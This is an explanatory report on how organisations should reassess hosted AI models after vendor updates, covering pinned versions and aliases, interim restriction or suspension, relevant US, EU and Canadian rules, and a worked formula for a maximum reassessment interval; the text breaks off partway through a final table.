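# Reassessing an AI system after its vendor updates the model: how long a deployer may wait, and whether to continue, restrict or suspend use meanwhile

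## What a vendor's update changes and what the deployer must decide

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence do not run the model themselves. Their software sends text or images over the internet to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model and sends back an answer. The company that makes and supplies the model is the vendor (laws tend to say "provider" or "developer"). The organisation that uses the model in its own work, and is responsible for that use, is the deployer. A careful deployer tests the model on its own tasks and reviews the risks before relying on it. But the vendor keeps changing the model, and any change can make some of that testing outdated. The deployer must then decide how soon to repeat its assessment, and whether to continue, restrict or suspend use in the meantime.

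A hypothetical benefits office receives claims as scans. Its software sends each scan to a hosted model, which identifies the type of claim and flags those that look urgent. Staff decide every claim, so the model affects only which queue a claim joins and how long it waits there. Before launch, the office tested the model on 2,000 old claims whose correct queues it already knew, and looked most closely at the urgent claims the model had missed. The office approved the system based on those results, which cover only the model and configuration it tested.

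Real offices do similar work. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scans about 25,000 letters a day for signs that the writer may need urgent help, according to its public record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025). DWP uses BART, an openly published model, on its own cloud platform, so no vendor can change the model from outside. Nevada's employment agency is closer to the invented office. It is rolling out a Google-run tool to process unemployment benefit appeals, with human verification, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

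### Chosen, redirected and silent changes

A model update is any change by the vendor that can alter how the deployer's system behaves, even if the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by layer. At the model layer, a vendor can train the model further or compress it to run more cheaply. At the system layer, it can rewrite the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), replace a safety filter, add a tool, or change the routing that decides which model handles a request. The vendor's own chatbot also differs from the interface that other companies' software uses. A change at either layer could send the benefits office's claims to different queues.

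What happens at the office on the day of an update depends largely on the model name its software requests. A pinned version is one that stays fixed and that the deployer can request by name until the vendor retires it. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and to release any changed model under a new one. OpenAI makes a similar promise about "snapshots" in *GPT-6 Astra*, its reference page for a model released in September 2026. An office on a pinned version sees no difference when the vendor releases a new model. Its testers can run the new model on the same 2,000 claims while the old one handles the day's post, and the office switches when the results are good enough.

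Organisations have long tested each numbered release of ordinary software before installing it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, want to restore that order for hosted models with "deployer-controlled adoption gates". The deployer writes down the behaviour it requires, with measurable thresholds, tests each category of risk separately, and holds the update back if any category fails. They argue that a vendor's release notes cannot replace this, because the notes describe general improvements and leave out the deployer's own formats, error handling and rules. That seems right for the benefits office, since no release note will mention whether a handwritten letter about an eviction still reaches the urgent queue.

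An adoption gate works only if the deployer can keep an update out of use until it passes, and a deployer that uses an alias cannot. An alias is a general model name that the vendor can redirect to a newer version. Abraham and Bucknall show that DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists redirections of the alias chat-latest on 6 August and 7 October 2026, each with a recommendation to use other models for production work. These changes were public, but an office that uses an alias can test the new model in its own setting only after the redirection, when live claims are already going to that model.

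A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed version. On Anthropic's service, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed version. Whether the model changes can also depend on the customer's settings. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, lets customers on its standard plans refuse automatic upgrades, accept each new default version, or upgrade when the current version expires. An office that names a dated version but accepts each new default is in effect using an alias.

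A silent update is a change in behaviour that the vendor does not publicly tie to a named version and date. The deployer is then using a system it has not assessed, without being told, and can detect the change only through its own monitoring. Pinning the model version reduces this risk but does not remove it. Anthropic acknowledges that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a fixed model can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. An office handling disability claims would have to check for itself whether a difference that is minor across all customers is also minor for those claims.

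Some changes that vendors publicly announce and date still reach deployers who have pinned a model's name. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault that had degraded both models' understanding of images, without changing their names. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, and an office that had tested either model on scanned forms during those three days would have needed to. In its *Changelog* entry for 13 March, OpenAI described a smaller fault of the same sort in GPT-5.4 and said no action was required. That may well be true of customers' code, but an office that sorts scans may still need to check its error rate.

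### The dates, and where to start counting

Five dates matter in an update. The first is usually the capability disclosure, when the vendor states what the new or changed model can do, in a release note, a contractual notice or a longer safety document called a system card. The availability date, often the same day, is when the deployer can first send requests to the model. The switch is when live work moves to it. The other two are the date the deployer completes its reassessment and, last, the retirement date, when the vendor stops serving the old version. A deployer using a pinned version can finish the reassessment before the switch, but one using an alias nearly always finishes it afterwards.

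Suppose the benefits office uses GPT-5 and finishes reassessing the replacement on 20 November 2026. OpenAI gave notice on 11 June that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December. It recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement, but released that model only on 29 September. OpenAI's dates in the table are real, and the office's are invented.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Distance from the completed reassessment |
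|---|---|---|
| 11 June | OpenAI gives notice of GPT-5's retirement | 162 days before |
| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol (disclosure and availability) | 52 days before |
| 6 October | The office switches, if it wants the new model early | 45 days before |
| 20 November | The office completes its reassessment | 0 |
| 1 December | The office switches, if it waits for the results | 11 days after |
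| 11 December | OpenAI shuts GPT-5 down | 21 days after |

The work took 162 days counted from the retirement notice, or 52 days counted from when GPT-6.1 Sol, the recommended replacement, became available. The notice is a bad starting point for judging the office's speed, since the office had no GPT-6.1 Sol to test for the first 110 days. It does matter for planning, because the six months' notice left the office only 73 days in which it could try the replacement.

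Counting from the switch instead measures how long claimants were exposed to an unassessed model. That is 45 days if the office switched early and zero if it waited, although the interval from disclosure is 52 days in both cases. A rule that counts only from the switch would also set no deadline for an office that keeps using the old model, which could reach that model's retirement date without having tested the new one.

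Organisations usually count their maximum interval, the longest delay they allow themselves, from the vendor's disclosure, which is public and which the deployer cannot move. But this limit alone does not prevent unassessed use. Microsoft promises at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. If an office accepts new defaults automatically and takes the full 30 days it allows itself from that notice, it can run an untested model for 16 days without breaking its own rule. After a silent update, there is no disclosure to count from. The office can count from when it notices the change, but it will not know how many claims went through before then.

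### What to do until the reassessment is complete

The deployer has three interim options once an update has reached its system or is about to. It can continue, which means the same users, the same cases and the same freedom for the system to act. It can suspend, sending no live work to the updated model until the reassessment is complete. The EU's AI Act uses the same word in the text at the European Commission's *Article 26*, for high-risk systems that deployers have reason to think present a risk. Or it can restrict, keeping the updated model in use for less than before. At the benefits office restriction could take these forms:

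| Form of restriction | One example | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer users | One regional team keeps access | Only clerks who used to sort claims by hand keep access |
| Fewer case types | The model sorts typed forms, and staff take handwritten letters | The model sorts changes of address but no disability claims |
| No independent action | The model proposes a queue and a clerk moves the claim | The software stops sending automatic requests for missing papers |
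| Mandatory human review | A clerk confirms every "not urgent" mark | A clerk sorts each claim without seeing the model's answer, then compares |

Limiting the number of users and adding human review reduce different risks. With fewer users, errors can affect fewer claimants, but the error rate per claim does not change. Human review catches errors only in the outputs that people check. If clerks check only the claims marked urgent, they will catch false alarms but miss urgent claims that the model put in the ordinary queue.

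Suspending the updated model requires a fallback, which can be an older version, another model, or staff. DWP describes its letter scanner as an addition to casework that continues as before, so turning the scanner off would remove an early warning but leave the ordinary handling of letters in place. An office that has moved its sorting clerks to other jobs has a harder choice, because suspension may create a backlog for its claimants.

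A deployer with a pinned version has a fourth option, often the most comfortable one, which is to stay on the old version for as long as somebody serves it. Once Microsoft retires a version, customers who refused automatic upgrades get errors, which amounts to suspension on a date the vendor chose. Customers who chose to upgrade on expiry get the next version, whether or not they have tested it. Sometimes another host keeps a model longer. Amazon's cloud listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own service, according to Abraham and Bucknall. But hosts can differ in filters and numerical precision, so switching hosts also calls for some testing. After a silent update, there may be no old version to request, because the model name the deployer already uses now leads to the changed system.

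### Why a better model can still need reassessment

Even when an update makes a model sort claims more accurately, the office using it still needs to assess, among other things, everything that depends on the model's output. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk. An update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. Two other systems, one advising on anaesthetic and one raising alarms on the ward, use that score as an input, but their makers validated them against the old scores. The ward alarm may now perform worse even though it hasn't itself been changed. The benefits office could have a similar problem with staffing. If it staffed its urgent team for 40 claims a day and the updated model correctly finds 90, nobody will be free to call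 the extra 50 people, who are in real need.

An update can also add new abilities. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, came with built-in computer use, the ability to operate software through screenshots of the screen. GPT-6.1 Sol can delegate parts of a task to subagents, a feature still in beta. Normally the deployer's own software has to turn such tools on, so a program that sends a scan and requests a queue does not start operating the case file just because the model behind it could. For the sorter, the deployer needs to check whether anyone has turned these tools on or plans to.

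The concern is more serious where staff have a general assistant from the vendor. CERRE describes a scenario in which a company connects such an assistant to its internal systems and the vendor later adds tool use and planning. The assistant might then take actions that contribute to a high-risk purpose, such as filtering job applicants, though nobody deployed it for that. Staff can also start using an assistant for such a purpose themselves, as in another of the paper's scenarios, where personnel staff begin using a general assistant to compare candidates. At a benefits office, an assistant approved for summarising letters could, after an update, become able to open the case system and draft a refusal. Rerunning the 2,000 old claims would not reveal this change, because that test measures only whether claims reach the right queue.

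Abraham and Bucknall propose a full re-evaluation when a model's capabilities shift beyond a set threshold, its pattern of refusals changes significantly, or a dangerous new capability appears. The first condition covers improvements as well as declines. Their proposal concerns disclosure and re-evaluation duties under regulation, and their thresholds are only illustrative, but a deployer can adapt the idea. The benefits office could decide in advance to reassess the system, regardless of its measured accuracy, whenever an update gives it a new tool, lets it complete a step that a clerk used to complete, or leads staff to use it for work the office never approved.

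## What laws and official guidance require

Few laws set a deadline for reassessing an AI system after its vendor changes it, and lawmakers withdrew two of the clearest ones before they took effect. New York has twice enacted and repealed a requirement that public bodies assess an automated system before any material change. Colorado's act would have given deployers 90 days after a change, but the state replaced it in May 2026, shortly before the duty was due to start. California's privacy regulations are in effect and allow 45 days, but only businesses have to follow them. US federal agencies, Canadian federal departments and some deployers in the EU must also renew their assessments in certain circumstances, but the rules don't set a fixed number of days.

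| Rule | Trigger | Start of the clock | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Use in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's acts of 2024 and 2025 (public bodies) | A material change that may alter the tool's outcome or effect | None, because the assessment comes first | Before the change, and every two years | Repealed in February 2026 | No use of the changed tool before assessment |
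| California's privacy regulations (businesses) | A change that adds or increases harms, or weakens safeguards | Date of the change | 45 calendar days, or sooner if feasible | In force since January 2026 | No duty to stop |
| Colorado's 2024 act (deployers of high-risk systems) | An intentional and substantial modification | Day the modification becomes available | 90 days, and every year | Replaced in May 2026 before it applied | No duty to stop |
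| US memorandum M-25-21 (federal agencies) | A significant modification | The agency decides | The agency decides | In force | Stop if the use does not meet minimum practices |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 | The deployer considers its assessment out of date | None | None | Applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring | Suspend if there is reason to think the system presents a risk |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions (federal departments) | A change in function or scope | The department decides | The department decides | In force | Backup plans for the highest-impact systems |

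### New York: assess before the change

New York's rule was the strictest of these. The version in the New York State Senate's *Impact assessments* (2025) required a government agency to assess an automated decision-making tool before first using it, at least every two years after that, and before any material change that might alter the tool's outcome or effect. Each assessment had to test for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and risks to public safety, among other things. If the agency found biased outcomes, it had to stop using the tool and any information the tool had produced. The benefits office described earlier would then have had to re-sort every waiting claim that the model had assigned to a queue.

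An agency with a pinned version could have complied by testing the new model while the old one kept working. With an alias, compliance would have been almost impossible, because the agency could start testing only after the alias had been redirected to the new model. The text made no exception for changes made by others, so an agency could have been in breach after a silent update without knowing it.

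No agency ever had to follow the rule, because it was repealed twice, each time before its delayed starting date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2024, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history of the law from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. In February 2025 the legislature removed the assessments, partly because of concerns that the law was unnecessarily burdensome. An act that Hochul signed in December 2025 restored them and extended them to local government, and an amendment in February 2026 removed them again. The think tank objects to the act's job protections, which every amendment kept, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate what happened to the assessments.

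The opening section of the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 9487* (2026) repeals the article containing the assessments, and BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026) records that the Senate's version of the bill became law on 13 February. However, the New York State Senate's *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (2026), a page of the online code last revised on 27 February 2026, still lists the article and gives its expiry date as 1 July 2028. That date probably comes from a later section of the bill, which gives the whole 2025 act an expiry date.

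The remaining duty is to publish. The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by state agencies* requires state agencies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions every year. Local governments and public universities must do the same "to the extent feasible". A tool that sorts benefit claims is not an employment tool, so these provisions set no deadline for a New York benefits office to reassess one.

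The original bill required agencies to submit an assessment at least 30 days before using a changed system. Critics argued that this wait would slow agencies down when speed mattered. Williams (2024), in *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations*, interviewed former officials of the state tax department, which uses automated rules to catch fraudulent refund claims. Argi O'Leary, a former deputy commissioner, said the wait would recur with every new fraud scheme, forcing the department to hold up returns during the filing season or keep paying fraudsters. The department credited its selection system, along with other tools and a specialist team, with stopping more than $400 million in incorrect refunds in 2013. Patrick Lyons, legislative director of a public employees' union that backed the bill, replied that a discriminatory process is easier to fix before it is in use.

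O'Leary's example is persuasive for changes that an agency makes itself, against opponents who adapt. It is less persuasive for a vendor's update, because an office with a pinned version usually loses only the improvement while it waits. Waiting becomes a problem when the pinned version is about to be retired. In the earlier example, the benefits office finishes its reassessment on 20 November and OpenAI shuts GPT-5 down on 11 December. With a 30-day wait after submission, the office could not switch before 20 December, and staff would have to sort the claims by hand for nine days. The filing period causes that gap, not the reassessment, so a rule that let the office switch as soon as it finished reassessing would avoid the gap and keep the protection.

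### California and Colorado: a number of days after the change

California Privacy Protection Agency regulations (2026) require businesses to assess certain uses of personal information before starting them. One such use is making a significant decision about a person with automated technology, for example in hiring or lending. The business must review the assessment at least every three years. After a material change, it must update the assessment "as soon as feasibly possible" and within 45 calendar days.

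The California Privacy Protection Agency's earlier draft required the update "immediately". The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) gives two reasons for allowing 45 days instead: businesses need time to consult the relevant employees and revise the document, and other deadlines under the same privacy law also run for 45 days. A deployer that uses the same limit in its own policy is adopting an administrative convention, because neither reason concerns how long it takes to test a model or how many people an unassessed model could harm in the meantime.

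Whether a vendor's update starts the 45 days depends on its effects. A change is material if it creates a new harm, makes a harm that the business has already identified more likely or more serious, or weakens a safeguard. The harms are those linked to privacy, but the agency's list is broad, and includes unlawful discrimination, lost economic opportunities, physical harm and distress. Suppose an employer uses a vendor's tool to rank job applicants:

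- The updated model ranks older applicants lower than before. Discrimination has become more likely, so the change is material.
- The updated model is as accurate as the old one but reports high confidence in nearly every ranking. The employer's safeguard was to have a recruiter check the low-confidence cases, and hardly any now reach the recruiter. The change is material because the safeguard is weaker.
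- The updated model is more accurate for every group and changes nothing else. The change is probably not material.

A change that only makes the tool less useful would not count either. The agency's draft also covered changes that reduce the benefits of a use, but the final text does not.

The regulations' examples of material changes include a new purpose, a change in the personal information needed, and complaints from consumers. A new model is not among the examples, but the list is open-ended, and lawyers writing in the National Law Review include changes to the technologies employed among possible material changes. That reading fits the text, where materiality depends on what a change does, regardless of who made it.

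The employer cannot know whether an update is material until it has compared the new model with the old one, and that comparison is a large part of the reassessment. If the update turns out to be material, the 45 days run from the date of the change. For example, if a silent update on 1 March makes the ranking worse for older applicants and the employer notices on 10 May, it has already missed the 15 April deadline. The sensible course is to run a short comparison after every known update and to keep monitoring for unknown ones.

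For a business with a pinned version, the processing changes only when it switches versions, so the count most naturally starts that day. Suppose a California lender has the same dates as the benefits office. If it switches to GPT-6.1 Sol on 6 October and the change is material, it has until 20 November to finish its assessment. If it waits until 1 December to switch, it will have finished the assessment before the count starts. Under any count from the switch, a business that stays on its old version has no deadline.

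The 45-day grace period applies only to changes to a use the business has already assessed, because a business must complete an assessment before it starts a covered use. If an update gives a general office assistant new abilities and managers begin using it to decide which applicants to reject, the company has started a new use, which it should have assessed first.

Businesses that were already running a covered system before 2026 have until 31 December 2027 to complete their first assessment, so many may have no assessment to update before then. The agency can demand a business's reports at any time, but the first routine filings, which will include the number of assessments conducted or updated, are not due until April 2028. There will therefore be little evidence for a while on whether companies meet the 45-day limit.

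The regulations also require a business that supplies automated technology for significant decisions to give its customers all the facts it has that they need for their own assessments. This duty applies if the technology was trained on personal information. The company selling a hiring tool fits this description better than the maker of the general-purpose model underneath it. The regulations set no deadline for providing the facts, so a customer could spend much of its 45 days waiting for them.

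These provisions do not require a business to stop the use during the 45 days. The stated goal of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit a use whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits, so a restriction would normally follow from the assessment's result. The person who approves the assessment must have a say in whether the business goes ahead with the use.

Colorado gave deployers a longer period for reassessment but started it earlier. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004*, which postponed the 2024 act from February to June 2026, reprints the deployer's duties. A deployer of a high-risk system had to assess it at least once a year, and within 90 days after any "intentional and substantial modification" became available. In an assessment after a modification, the deployer also had to state how far its use had matched the developer's intended uses.

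The 90 days ran from the date the modified system became available, so the deadline applied even to a deployer that had not yet switched. GPT-6.1 Sol became available on 29 September, so the office's deadline would have been 28 December. By then GPT-5 would have been gone for 17 days, so an office that used the whole period would have had to run the new model unassessed or sort claims without it. The act did not require deployers to suspend a modified system while they assessed it, but they had to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination throughout. Developers had up to 90 days to tell known deployers about newly discovered discrimination risks, so a deployer could have received a warning on the day its own assessment was due.

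Colorado's replacement act requires companies that supply covered systems to tell deployers about material updates to those systems. The notice gives the deployer a date to count from, but does not by itself determine how long the deployer may take to reassess the system.

### Rules that leave the number to the deployer

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact, with or without human review, if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

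Before deploying such a system, the agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. An agency without access to the model can send it test cases and check the answers, as the benefits office does with its 2,000 old claims. The assessment must include a schedule for periodic reassessment and a procedure for reassessing after a significant modification. OMB lets the agency set the deadline in days. An independent reviewer within the agency examines the assessment, and a named person signs to accept the risk.

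If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. OMB does not say whether a use falls out of compliance on the day a vendor changes the model. The most natural reading is that it stays compliant while the agency follows its own reassessment procedure. If that procedure allows 20 days, an agency still testing on day 10 can point to it. If the agency has no result by day 30, the use probably no longer meets the practices, and the agency should discontinue it. An agency that sets no time limit has much more room to argue that it still complies.

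OMB also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. This situation could arise if a vendor retires the old model before the agency has fully assessed the new one, and turning the system off would stop payments. The officer still needs a written risk assessment of the particular system, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must normally publish a summary too.

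The other exception lets an agency run a pilot without the full set of practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. Where possible, the people affected must be able to opt in or out. The exception covers "a proposed AI use case", which suits a small trial of a new system but not moving every claimant to an updated model.

Whether a federal agency's claims sorter counts as high-impact is arguable. OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes includes decisions on federal benefits, but the model in the example only chooses a queue. An official could document that its output is not a principal basis for any decision on a claim. One could argue in response that a three-week wait materially affects a claimant facing eviction, and that the model largely determines the wait. The agency should reconsider the question after an update, since a model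 that begins to draft decisions may become high-impact.

Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. An update alone is unlikely to be such a reason, but a test showing that an updated triage model misses many more urgent cases than the previous version could be.

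Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Under Article 27(2), a deployer must update the assessment if it considers that any element, including the specific risks or the arrangements for human oversight, has changed or is out of date. The Act sets no deadline for the update. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include hiring and eligibility for public benefits.

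Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, similarly requires a department to complete an impact assessment before putting a system into production, and to update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The directive also addresses fallbacks more directly than most of the other rules. For systems in the two highest of four impact levels, the department must have a contingency plan or backup in case the system becomes unavailable.

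### Which updates are large enough to count

Each of these rules has a threshold below which an update requires nothing, and the thresholds differ more than their similar wording suggests. For example, an update might make the benefits office's model more accurate overall but cause it to miss more urgent handwritten letters. New York's text would have required the office to assess this update, because it may change the outcome. The update would meet California's test if a business were running the system, because a harm has become more likely for some people. OMB defines a significant modification as one that meaningfully alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The update also meets this definition, because the office's old figure for missed urgent claims is now misleading for handwritten letters.

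Colorado's 2024 act was less certain to require a reassessment before the next annual review. It defined a substantial modification as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, so the office's duty would have depended on which claimants write by hand. If they are mostly older or disabled, the risk is easy to foresee. If they are a cross-section of all claimants, the office could have had no duty under the act to reassess until that review, even for a serious new fault.

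If the update had made no one worse off, New York's wording would still have covered it, but California's and Colorado's probably would not have. OMB's definition would cover it only if the improvement changed what the system does to people, as the earlier jump from 40 urgent claims a day to 90 arguably did.

CERRE's paper on evolving AI systems raises a harder case, in which a vendor replaces the model that a hiring tool runs on. Under the AI Act, the company that supplies a high-risk hiring tool must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before selling the tool and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the supplier did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the tool's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

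Swapping the model does not change the tool's purpose, which is still to rank applicants. The supplier must assess the tool again only if the accuracy figures, bias checks or oversight instructions in its file no longer hold for the new model and it had not planned for the swap. A change in individual applicants' rankings does not by itself require a new assessment.

A supplier might state in its original assessment that it will replace the model from time to time, and set limits on accuracy and on differences between groups that any replacement must meet. A replacement within those limits is a planned change and does not require a new conformity assessment. Colorado's act contained a similar but narrower exception. It covered only systems that continue to learn after release, and only changes that the deployer had determined in advance in its first impact assessment and that appeared in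 the technical documentation.

These exceptions sensibly spare a supplier from repeating a full assessment for changes it has already examined. But the supplier examines them on its own test cases, which may be quite different from an employer's applicants. Article 13 requires the supplier to include planned changes in the instructions for use, so the employer can choose which ones to test for itself. This testing may be voluntary, because a private employer is generally outside Article 27, which covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. The employer's main duty after the swap is to monitor the tool and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

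### Banks and the use of unvalidated models

In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US bank supervisors expected banks to do the same for all models, including vendors' models: validate them before use, validate material changes, and review them at least once a year. The supervisors accepted that a bank sometimes could not finish validating a model before using it, but expected the bank to document the gap, tell users and senior management, and limit the uncertainty with other controls. If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was to use the model only under very tight constraints, if at all.

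US regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026, and the new version excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). It still covers a bank's conventional credit models, but it leaves the bank to set its own timetable for reassessing a hosted language model that reads customers' letters. The exclusion is unfortunate because vendors change those models more often than a bank changes its own scorecards.

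The UK's equivalent, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, allows a bank to use an unvalidated model as a temporary exception, which the bank must report to managers who can approve or refuse it. This is close to a legal form of the "restrict" option, because the bank keeps using the model but with an end date, compensating controls and a person who has agreed to the risk. Other deployers could adopt this arrangement without waiting for a regulator, and it would suit a benefits office that gets no notice before an alias is redirected to a new model. Canada's guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, adjusts the depth of review to each model's risk rating.

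### Fixed deadlines or deadlines set by risk

Anybody can check whether a fixed deadline was met. An auditor with two dates can tell whether a California business took more than 45 days, without judging how risky the system was. The deployer's managers also cannot extend the deadline when testers are busy or a result looks inconvenient. OMB's approach offers less protection against delay, because an agency writes its own procedure and decides whether a modification is significant. The independent reviewer and the signature provide some discipline, but both come from inside the agency.

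The argument against a fixed deadline is that no single number of days suits every system. Suppose the benefits office receives 40 urgent claims a day and an update raises the share the model misses from 5 to 10 per cent. Over 45 calendar days, or about 32 working days, the model would send about 64 more urgent claims to the ordinary queue. That is far too long for the benefits office, but a company whose assistant suggests headings for internal memos could wait 45 days or considerably longer without harming anyone.

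Long fixed periods can also exceed the time between releases. OpenAI redirected its chat-latest alias on 6 August 2026 and again on 7 October, 62 days later. Under a 90-day rule, a deployer could have used the August model the whole time the alias pointed to it without an assessment ever falling due. Under a 45-day rule, the assessment would have been due on 20 September, and its results would have described the model in use for only 17 days. Deployers that rely on an alias need either a much shorter deadline or a pinned version.

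Deadlines set by risk handle this better in principle, since a deployer can require assessment before use for a model that handles urgent claims and allow two months for a memo assistant. But somebody has to estimate the risk before anyone has tested the model, and that person is often the manager who wants to keep using it. A release note that describes a modest improvement makes it tempting to estimate the risk as low.

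The two approaches are fairly easy to combine, and California's rule partly does so by requiring the business to act as soon as it feasibly can, and within 45 days at most. But feasibility depends on the deployer's capacity rather than the danger to the people affected. A better internal rule would set a fixed outer limit for every system and shorter limits for systems that can do more harm, all written down before any update arrives. No regulator has yet shown from results which time limits work. New York's and Colorado's rules produced no compliance record, and California's has been in force for less than a year.

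## How a maximum interval can be calculated

A deployer with no legal deadline, or one that wants a shorter deadline than the law sets, can work out a limit from the harm it is prepared to accept. It divides the extra harm it will tolerate from an unassessed update by the extra harm the update could do each day if it is as bad as is plausible:

longest delay = accepted extra harm ÷ extra harm per day in a credible worst case

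The answer is the number of days the updated model may do live work before the reassessment is complete.

### A worked example

The benefits office in our example handles 400 claims a day (all figures are invented). With the old version, 1% of claims, or 4 a day, end in a harmful error, meaning one that leaves the claimant worse off, such as an urgent claim being put in the ordinary queue. The office thinks a bad update might raise the rate to 2.5%, or 10 a day, which is 6 more. Its managers will accept 60 extra harmful errors in total. At 6 extra errors a day, the office would reach that limit in 10 working days, so it has that long from the switch to reassess the system.

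The figure of 60 extra errors is a judgement about other people's losses, so it cannot be calculated. The office already tolerates 1,000 errors a year (4 a day over 250 working days), and one bad update would add 6% to that. The managers should settle the figure in advance, as with the time limits. Otherwise they may work backwards to it from however long the testers say they need.

The office can also lengthen the limit by reducing the daily harm. Suppose 80% of the extra errors would fall in the 100 highest-stakes claims, which clerks can pick out by the type of form. If the clerks take over those claims, 1.2 extra errors a day remain and the limit becomes 50 days. If the errors were instead spread evenly, only a quarter would fall in those claims, leaving 4.5 a day and a limit of 13 days. Both limits assume that the clerks make no more mistakes than the old version did.

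The formula counts days of live use, but a maximum interval usually runs from the vendor's disclosure, so the office has to add the days between disclosure and first use. In the earlier timetable, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and the office could switch to it on 6 October. Ten working days of use would end on 19 October, so the maximum interval is 20 calendar days. The office finished its reassessment on 20 November. At 6 extra errors per working day, using the model until then would have risked about 200 extra errors, against an allowance of 60.

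After a silent update, the days before anyone noticed also count toward the maximum interval. If the office discovers the change after 4 days, it may already have used 24 of its 60 allowed errors, and has 6 days left.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes a steady volume of work. If claims double in January, the office uses up its allowance in 5 days. Setting the limit in claims instead of days fixes this. The allowance of 60 errors divided by a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the error rate gives a limit of 4,000 claims, however long they take to arrive.

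The calculation also assumes that every error adds the same amount of harm. Some errors do less harm because the office can still correct them. If claims wait 15 days in the ordinary queue and the reassessment finishes on day 10, clerks can search the queue and pull out the urgent ones. Other errors do more harm in combination. If all 60 errors affect deaf claimants, there is a discrimination problem that the total doesn't show. The office can set separate allowances for the harms it worries about most and use whichever limit is shortest. For example, it might accept no more than 3 extra errors that could make someone lose their home. If the worst case is one such error every two days, that limit is 6 days, which overrides the 10-day limit.

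The formula is least reliable for rare catastrophes. Suppose an update lets the model close files, and once in 100,000 claims a fault stops payments to 5,000 people. At 400 claims a day, an average of 20 people a day would lose their payments, so an allowance of 60 people would let the office wait three days. There would be about a 1.2% chance of the fault occurring in that time, and it would leave 5,000 people unpaid, more than 80 times the allowance.

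For harm of this kind, it makes more sense to limit the probability of harm than the average harm. If the office will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of the disaster, and each day carries a 0.4% chance, it can wait at most a fortieth of a day. In practice, the office should leave the new ability off until it has tested that ability. Ordinary sampling would not help much. After 950 test claims with no such fault, the office could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 300. At the office's volume, a rate of 1 in 300 would mean more than one disaster a day.

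### How long the testing takes

A limit of 10 days is useful only if the office can gather useful evidence about the new model in that time. It already has 2,000 old claims with known queues, and could run the new model on them in an afternoon. But those claims date from before launch, and forms and claimants change. Suppose the office therefore wants evidence from recent claims, and its clerks can label 100 a day by reading each one and recording whether the model's choice was a harmful error.

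The number of labels depends on how small a rise the office wants to detect and how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a one-sided 5% level with 80% power. If nothing has changed, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, and if the rate really has gone from 1% to 2.5%, the test notices 80% of the time. The standard approximation for comparing two rates is:

labels per version = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.025 × 0.975) ÷ 0.015²

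This comes to 942, or about 950 with some margin. If the office has the old version's results on file, it needs 950 labels for the new version, which take about 10 days. If not, it must also label 950 of the old version's past decisions, which brings the total to about 19 days.

An office that continues unchanged has just enough time for the test in the better case, but none to review the results or get a signature. In the worse case, it overruns by 9 days and risks 54 more errors. If staff take over the 100 highest-stakes claims, the 50-day limit leaves ample time for either test.

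Smaller rises are harder to catch within their own limit. Halving the rise doubles the risk limit but roughly triples the labels:

| Rise in harmful errors | Extra errors a day | Days until 60 extra errors | Labels for the new version | Days of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 4% | 12 | 5 | 330 | 4 |
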